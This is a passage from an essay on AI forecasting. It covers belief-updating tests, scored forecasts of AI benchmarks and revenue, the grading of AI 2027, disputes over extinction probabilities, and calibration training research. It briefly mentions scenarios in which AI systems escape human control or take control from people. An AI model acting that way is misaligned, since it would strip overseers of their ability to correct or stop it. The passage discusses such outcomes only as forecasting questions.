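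thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes after reading METR's report, having already made large ones when the AI companies described their own progress. He thinks that people who were surprised should have moved months earlier. He also worries, as thezvi wrote after the AI Futures update, that some have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. So the same jump may be a late correction by people who had moved too little, or an overreaction to one striking report, or some of each.

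The test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting and option prices can separate these over many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) had derived it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict which way their own forecast will move next. If they could, they should have moved already. So if the forecast is now p, the average of the possible next forecasts P must also be p. The expected squared movement is then

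E[(P − p)²] = E[P²] − p².

The uncertainty in a forecast is its variance, p(1 − p), and the expected reduction in it is

p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)] = E[P²] − p².

When people react correctly to new information, the movement in their forecasts equals the reduction in their uncertainty, on average. If movement exceeds reduction over many forecasts, people are reacting too strongly, or to noise, and if it falls short, they are probably reacting too weakly.

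Suppose someone's forecasts of an event are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The four changes are 0.3, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. Movement is the sum of their squares, 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.26. Uncertainty rose from 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.08. Movement exceeds reduction by 0.34, and the forecaster seems to have overreacted badly.

Yet a perfectly rational person could produce this series. Suppose that at 0.2, the next news has a 40% chance of raising the forecast to 0.5 and a 60% chance of cutting it to 0. After that, each piece of news has two equally likely results: 0.3 or 0.7 from a forecast of 0.5, 0 or 0.6 from 0.3, and 0.4 or 0.8 from 0.6. Every step is fair because the possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances, average out at the old one. The chance of getting this exact series is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. One rational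 forecaster in 20 would therefore look this bad through luck, and others would look too sluggish. The equality holds for averages over many series, so one series can't prove whether a forecaster is rational.

New data can also reasonably leave a forecaster less sure of a date. When a reader asked whether uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive should shrink after another year of data, a reply on the AI Futures Project blog said that we should expect it to fall but that it could easily rise. If progress disappoints, the possible dates spread out over more years.

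Unexpectedly, the test also counts steady drift as too little movement. Someone who moves from 0.2 to 1 in eight steps of 0.1 has a total squared movement of 0.08 (8 × 0.01), while their uncertainty falls by 0.16. They should have taken the evidence into account in fewer, larger steps. If many forecasters keep shortening their timelines a bit at a time and AGI then arrives early, their records will look like this, which is thezvi's complaint. If the recent changes reverse in a year or two, the forecasters will have moved too much.

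Nobody can yet run the test properly on AI timelines. It needs forecasts of many different events, because a hundred people who all respond to METR's report provide something closer to one series than to a hundred. Each series also has to consist of repeated estimates of the probability that the same event will happen by the same deadline. The medians in the table aren't estimates of this kind, and the AI Futures Project has over time changed both its methods and the milestone it emphasizes.

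## How extreme and moderate forecasts scored

Few forecasts about AI have come due, and most of the ones that did were about test scores or company revenue a year or two ahead. Forecasters usually underestimated test scores, and some of the worst misses came from people who had been nearly sure that AI would fail. People who expected little change in jobs and economic growth have been right so far.

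### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity and answered 172 questions, many about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results that later happened.

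| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% probability, for a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts gave it 8.6%, nearly four times as much, but their score of 0.84 is hardly better.

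Together, the four results probably favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of roughly two to four, about as much as one question would alone. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives a factor of about 65, but this treats the questions as independent, and a single fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, accounts for all four results.

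Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

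Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did worse on AI, so they must have done better on other subjects. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

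Individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions about unlikely events can make a rule that always answers "no" look better than it is. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who says 0% every time beats one who correctly says 5%. The forecaster who says 5% would win over enough questions, but there were only 38.

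Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the group to the top sixth. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

### Bolder forecasters in 2025

A later survey attracted people who expected much more from AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 respondents, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Around the start of 2025, they forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of the year.

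| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

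These forecasts would have sounded wild to most people, but two were almost exactly right, two were too low and only one was too high. Within the survey, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

The respondents were less accurate about risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, a 65% chance that it would do so for the models' ability to act independently, and a 30% chance for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Questions like these require forecasters to predict a company's decisions as well as its technology.

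The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was much too cautious about AI's progress in programming. In late 2025, the median panelist expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median panelist expected.

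A reader replied that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that some model would do so was higher because more than one company was trying. Some of the jump may have been luck. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, perhaps because the set of problems changes, and luck alone could hardly explain a score that high.

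Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his tally includes his own forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts look likely to fall within his ranges, and the other two were much too slow. He did better on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, while most people expected three, which AI reached in April.

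He says two mistakes led him to underestimate AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide rapid improvement. People generally underestimate exponential growth in a similar way.

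The compromise between the two trends fits Kahneman and Tversky's advice about thin evidence. A few months of faster progress were weak evidence of a permanent change, so it was sensible to pull the estimate back toward the old trend. The correction made these forecasts worse, but it would have made them better if the old trend had returned, so one such episode can't show whether the advice is sound.

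Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, according to Todd. He suggests that someone could have done well by assuming that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That rule is harder to use in advance than to state afterwards. A threefold delay adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but it adds six years to a forecast of AGI in three years.

### How fast *AI 2027* came true

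*AI 2027* predicted events with specific dates, and its writers at the AI Futures Project have graded it twice. In early 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, ten months of progress in the scenario would take about 15 months. In August, they raised the estimate to 70–90%.

The result depends on how the graders average the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power. The graders thought this gave one subject too much weight, so they averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. By August they had also dropped some older predictions, including test scores for mid-2025. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise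 from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping a result like that tends to raise the average, so progress may have sped up less between the two gradings than it appears from the figures.

A single score can also combine a prediction that was too slow with one that was too fast. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a score of 80% averaged company revenue, which had run ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which had fallen behind it. Another low score was largely due to the graders revising their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Nobody had measured this speedup directly, so the score compares one estimate with another.

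The scenario accurately described AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable and hard to sell to ordinary users. Its political predictions have been less accurate. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders think they would have heard if that had happened. It also predicted that the American public would be far more preoccupied with AI than surveys show. Finally, it put the other leading American companies three to nine months behind the first, when they were at most about two months apart.

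The most extreme events in *AI 2027* are not yet due. A scenario can be right about how fast companies improve their systems and wrong about whether the systems escape control. The team's more cautious judgements are also hard to grade. Their old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland overruled it and said 2030, and in August he was glad he had. By November he expected AI to reach a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If he is right this time, the model's date was too late and his 2030 date was even further off.

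### Revenue, jobs and unchecked proofs

Even enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI describes expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

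AI revenue again exceeded forecasts in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

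Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there haven't been any. This is compatible with the growth in revenue, because $100 billion is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion America's economy produces each year. AI was assisting with 5.7% of working tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4% most forecasters expected but still a small share.

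Forecasts of little change are easy to get right over a short period and hard to score. In early 2025, Todd wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." Nobody can say exactly what result would have proved him wrong. People who expected dramatic effects took a bigger risk of being wrong. Epoch AI's respondents thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and 0.625% did. Some had forecast more than 5%, because they expected job losses to alarm people.

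Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The test scores and GDP figures mostly fit this, but revenue doesn't. Customers are paying five times as much as a year ago, so they presumably find AI more useful, even if national statistics don't show it.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, but formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted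 something similar in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

If the proof holds, the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late. If it fails, people who counted it as confirming a forecast will have to retract that claim, and the forecasts for 2027 will still be unresolved. The Olympiad result and the test scores show that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics whether or not the proof holds, but the size of their error depends on it.

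### How the choice of questions tilts the record

A question that asks when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. If a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and one does, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if we look only at settled questions, we see just the milestone that came sooner than expected and conclude that the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. The tournament's Olympiad question asked for a year, so it could mislead us in this way. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they resolve whatever happens.

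The choice of test also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Companies try to raise their scores on well-known tests, and researchers tend to write tests that are just beyond what current systems can do, so scores on these tests will rise faster than AI's ability to do a typical job. Somebody who chose questions about household robots or hospital waiting times might find that forecasters had expected too much progress.

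People also choose which forecasters to remember. Tim Harford, a columnist for the *Financial Times*, describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. Babson's method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily. Todd includes his own failures, which makes his tally more trustworthy, but he chose which of his remarks counted as forecasts and judged some of them himself.

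Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the predictions were unlikely and poor if they were very likely, but we can't tell which they were without a probability for each.

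Bold forecasts about the more distant future are even harder to score. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. These grades don't yet support an overall verdict, because four of the eight predictions have no answer and the three on track could still fail.

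The larger problem is that most of these forecasts covered the same two years. AI improved faster after 2024 than before, so forecasters who missed that change were wrong on many tests at once. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026, but because the errors shared a cause, they are better evidence about that period than about a permanent habit. If progress slows, forecasters may overestimate it.

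### Whether short-range accuracy bears on extinction

The tournament's organizers hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust by checking who was right about the near future. If the most accurate participants had all tended toward the same view of long-run dangers, that would have been some reason to favor that view.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could have missed a weak connection. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imprecisely, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the risks roughly as much as inaccurate ones, so we can't use their short-run accuracy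 to decide which of them to believe. Skill at short-range forecasting may still help with long-range questions.

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to both rapid AI progress and extinction. Their success on the resolved AI questions supports their extinction forecasts only in part, because extinction requires both very powerful AI and a disaster caused by it, and the scores mainly test forecasts of how soon AI becomes powerful. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 20% chance of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2100, and a 2% chance that such AI, if built, would kill everyone. The product is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the test results persuade them to raise the 20% to 80%, the product becomes 1.6%, about half the experts' median of 3%. The rest of the gap comes from different views of what powerful AI would do, which no resolved question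 has tested.

Two of the organizers had anticipated the difficulty three months before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it's hard to find near-term events that stand in for the distant ones. Some of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

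### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all numerical estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or citing their own forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for estimates of extinction from AI.

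They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to threaten civilization would occur, even though nobody has seen one. AI forecasters have no comparable observations or physics to work from. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but these are little help in estimating whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The middle half of the experts' estimates in the tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%.

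Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it sets no limit on the penalty for giving a probability of 0 to something that then happens. Even an honest estimate may hide the forecaster's doubt. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, and a policymaker who hears "5%" won't know that the forecaster considers a negligible risk just as likely as a serious one.

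Their most technical argument is that people who exaggerate small risks can't be identified from their forecasting records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. For an event with a true probability q below 1%, that forecaster's extra Brier penalty averages (0.01 − q)², which is never more than 0.0001. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster had the better score.

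The number is that large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only the roughly 800 questions about events with a chance below 1% would matter. A simpler check needs even fewer questions. If 300 unrelated disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 95% chance of at least one, so someone who predicts 1% for all of them and sees none has probably exaggerated. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has 300 comparable questions about AI disasters, and a forecaster who did well on them might still be wrong about extinction.

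In the tournament's later results, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice that if people must rely on somebody's estimates, they should rely on the superforecasters', because specialists generally forecast worse.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book about prediction, also takes the spread of estimates as evidence that forecasters are "clueless". As The Irish Times reports, one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while the tournament's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The outcomes and deadlines differ, but not by enough to explain so wide a gap. Yet Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to judge without some estimate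 of one's own.

She also objects that attention to these forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises to protect them. This could be true even if the forecasts were accurate, so the objection is about how to publish a probability, not whether it is right.

*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares AI forecasts with the computer models of the 1970s that predicted ecological collapse from overpopulation. Recht argues that charts and simulations make a guess look objective and shut out people who lack the technical language, even though the decisions affect them too. He also discounts the success of *AI 2027*, which drew on what engineers, executives and investors said they intended to do. Those people then spent enormous sums doing it, so he calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts".

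A prediction that comes true because powerful people wanted it to is still correct, and people preparing for the result still need it. But Recht's point limits what the success proves. It is easy to predict that companies with money and a plan will buy more computers and sell more AI. No company plans to lose control of its systems, so accurate predictions of companies' plans are weak evidence about that danger.

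### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it, and its decision implies something about the probability. Suppose a safety policy costs $100 billion and would prevent a fifth of the risk of a disaster that costs $100 trillion. The policy pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above

100 billion / (0.2 × 100 trillion) = 0.5%.

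An official who accepts these figures and rejects the policy because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.5%. Writing down this threshold doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable, but it shows which disagreements matter. The decision depends on whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, but not on whether it is 3% or 12%, since both of those are above the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that "a fifth" is as much a guess as the probability. One of their readers made the related argument that AI risk lacks the clear baseline of asteroid risk, which is what happens if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. Companies try to make their AI systems controllable simply to sell them, so an estimate of the chance of doom depends on both the danger and people's unknown efforts to prevent it.

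Forecasters who avoid numbers still make judgements of probability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, and a reader objected that they couldn't be confident of this if the risk is as uncertain as they say. Harford recounts that Tetlock turned to numerical forecasts partly because experts who use words like "may" and "soon" are rarely held to account. People can still disagree about what a number means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for the label. But because she gave a number, they could see how much they disagreed with her.

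Their strongest argument, which concerns legitimacy, is that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they can examine, and "an expert's intuition says 10%" is not one. They therefore place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Véliz's remarks suggest that the other side bears a burden too. The people who carry most of the risk from AI, she says, are not the ones making the decisions, so they could also ask for a reason.

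Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that tries to give forecasters something they can check. Its automated forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can score the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. The project extrapolates from small losses to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with their size. AI forecasters would have to work out that relationship from the small disasters, and a system that can take control from people might not follow it.

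## Whether calibration training works

In calibration training, people practice on questions that already have answers and see how often they are right. The hope is that this will also teach them how sure to be about the future, including events they can't practice forecasting, such as human extinction. Training has helped in several experiments, but most used trivia or questions that resolved within about a year, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of a distant technology.

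### A training session

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. Trainees answer two kinds of general-knowledge questions. They judge whether statements such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus" are true or false and give their confidence, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They also estimate quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

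They then compare each range with an equivalent bet. They imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is inside their range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. Someone who prefers the wheel believes the range has less than a 90% chance of being right and should widen it, while someone who prefers to bet on the range should narrow it. They keep adjusting until they have no preference. They can also check each end separately, for example by asking whether they are 95% sure that Shakespeare was born after their earliest year.

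Most people who try this prefer the wheel and widen their range, but not by enough. The course therefore tells them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it. In another exercise, called a premortem, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why it might be.

Then the trainees see the answers. On the true-or-false questions, a trainee whose confidence averaged 75% over 20 statements should have got about 15 right. With more answers, they can draw a graph with stated probability along the bottom and the share of correct answers up the side. If they are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If only 75% of their "90%" answers were right, they should say 75% the next time they feel equally sure. They then take another of the course's six tests.

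### Eleven out of twenty

Suppose a trainee gives 20 ranges at 90% confidence, and 11 of them contain the answer. A calibrated person would average 18. The chance that a calibrated person misses exactly m times is

C(20, m) × 0.1^m × 0.9^(20 − m),

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m questions out of 20. Adding this up for nine or more misses gives about 0.006%, or one chance in 17,000. The trainee was almost certainly overprecise.

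This calculation treats the questions as unrelated. If all 20 are about city populations, someone who overestimates city sizes will miss many of them for the same reason, so the result is weaker evidence of poor calibration.

If errors follow a bell curve, the trainee should make the ranges about 2.2 times as wide. A range that contains the answer 55% of the time extends about 0.76 standard deviations on either side of its middle, and a 90% range extends about 1.64. A forecast that a technology will arrive between 2034 and 2044 would become roughly 2028 to 2050.

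However, 20 questions are too few to estimate the multiplier precisely. Someone who scores 11 might give ranges that contain the answer between 32% and 77% of the time in the long run (a 95% confidence interval), so the right multiplier could be from 1.4 to 4. A short test is even less useful for detecting mild overprecision.

| How often a person's 90% ranges really contain the answer | Chance of scoring 17 or more out of 20 | Chance of scoring 14 to 16 | Chance of scoring 13 or fewer |
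|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 55% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87% |

The course tells trainees that calibrated people typically score between 17 and 19 out of 20. But someone whose ranges are right only 80% of the time will score at least 17 on two tests out of five. On a 100-question test, a calibrated person would average 90 and the other person 80, give or take three or four, so we would seldom confuse them.

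### Learning to be less sure

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports a classic experiment in which people gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The two experiments trained just 24 people. Since one round of feedback was nearly enough, participants may have learned to shift their numbers by a standard amount without getting better at telling their good guesses from their bad ones.

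Kelly and Mandel found stronger evidence of such a shift. They asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts to give ranges for the populations of large cities before and after the course. Miscalibration, the gap between 90% and the share of an analyst's ranges that contained the answer, fell by 1.05 standard deviations. The averages in the paper imply that the ranges contained the answer roughly four times in ten before the course and seven times in ten after it, so the analysts were still overprecise.

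On true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more underconfident by 0.37 standard deviations. Improvement on one kind of question also didn't predict improvement on the other, although both were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered people's confidence. It covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and in a premortem people only look for reasons they might be wrong.

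The study had no control group, so taking a second test may have caused some of the change. Most analysts also took that test within a few days of the course, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

Lower confidence helps a forecaster who gives a ten-year range when the evidence justifies 30 years, but it would harm one who is already too cautious, like the participants in the poker-chip experiments. An organization therefore needs to know which mistake its forecasters make before it buys them a course.

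Good calibration also doesn't prove that people have learned about the subject, since they can achieve it by always stating the base rate. Ranges are even easier to manipulate. A trainee can score 18 out of 20 by making 18 ranges wide enough to be certain of containing the answer and two narrow enough to be certain of missing it. One of the analysts repeatedly gave city populations well above ten billion, more than the world's population, though probably not to manipulate the score.

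A scoring rule that takes account of width removes this loophole. One common rule for 90% ranges is

score = width of the range + 20 × the distance by which it misses,

where lower is better and a range that contains the answer has no miss to count. Suppose a technology arrives in 2043. A forecast of 2035 to 2040 scores 5 + 20 × 3, or 65. A forecast of 2028 to 2058 scores 30, and a forecast of 2000 to 3000 scores 1,000. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed two other rules for ranges and a set of "Practical" rules for predictions that are simply right or wrong, all meant to make sense to trainees who aren't statisticians.

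### Prompt answers

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They give a probability of rain, find out the next day whether it rained, and do it again. Murphy and Winkler's 1977 study made them famous among psychologists for how closely their probabilities matched how often it rained. Kelly and Mandel note that experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are also very well calibrated, and they too learn the outcomes quickly.

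Fast feedback may be only part of the explanation. Meteorologists also have good models and long records of past weather, while someone forecasting a new technology has neither.

Experiments on feedback alone have had mixed results. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and telling them how well their probabilities matched the outcomes improved their calibration. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) found in two experiments that simply telling people the actual inflation rate made them less overconfident, and that the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped.

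The largest recent test, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), found that neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group. The test asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities had more people and how confident they were. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another group also received a score based on the Practical scoring rule and, after each block of questions, heard whether they had been over- or underconfident.

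The subject of the questions may explain part of the difference. A person who has overestimated inflation several times can lower the next forecast. Learning that one city is larger than another helps much less with the next pair. Technology forecasts may be more like the city questions, because each technology is late or early for its own reasons. Martin and Mandel also point out that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced instructors.

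### A year of world events

The strongest evidence that training can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team including Tetlock that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers forecast events such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training that lasted less than an hour, then scored everyone's forecasts for about nine months. In 2014, Mellers and her colleagues reported on the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covered all four.

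The training taught people to look for comparable cases, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year, by between 6% and 12%. Measured against the differences between individual forecasters, the advantage was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. In the second year, for example, 205 trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and 194 untrained ones averaged 0.39. (The team used the original version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

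Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who forecast 30 or fewer questions in a year. If the training affected who dropped out, the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. But the result appeared in four separate years, with different questions each time.

Better calibration accounts for only part of the gain. In the first year, a separate group learned to explore scenarios and question assumptions, and its scores improved by 11%, about as much as those of the group taught about probability. Yet the scenario lessons had no effect on overconfidence. They also didn't cause the damage that Tetlock's earlier scenario exercise had, perhaps because they taught people to keep their probabilities consistent with one another.

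Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied confidence directly, using nearly half a million forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. For each forecast, they compared the stated probability of the outcome that the person thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
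|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by about two points. Roughly two-thirds of that came from lowering people's confidence and the rest from making them right more often. The effect was statistically reliable for people who worked alone, but not for those in teams. The researchers were surprised that the effect didn't fade during the forecasting year. Forecasters also saw their scores when questions closed, which may have helped them remember the training.

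The training didn't eliminate overconfidence in the most extreme forecasts. People said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts but were right in only 84% of those, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence. In all four groups, accuracy fell as confidence approached 100%. Very confident forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

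Experience didn't help much either. People in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Even untrained forecasters who worked alone were only about four points overconfident, compared with an average of nine in earlier research, so something other than training must explain most of the forecasters' good calibration. They were well educated and keen, and they knew they would be scored. They also had to answer in a form that makes some mistakes harder.

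### A probability for every interval

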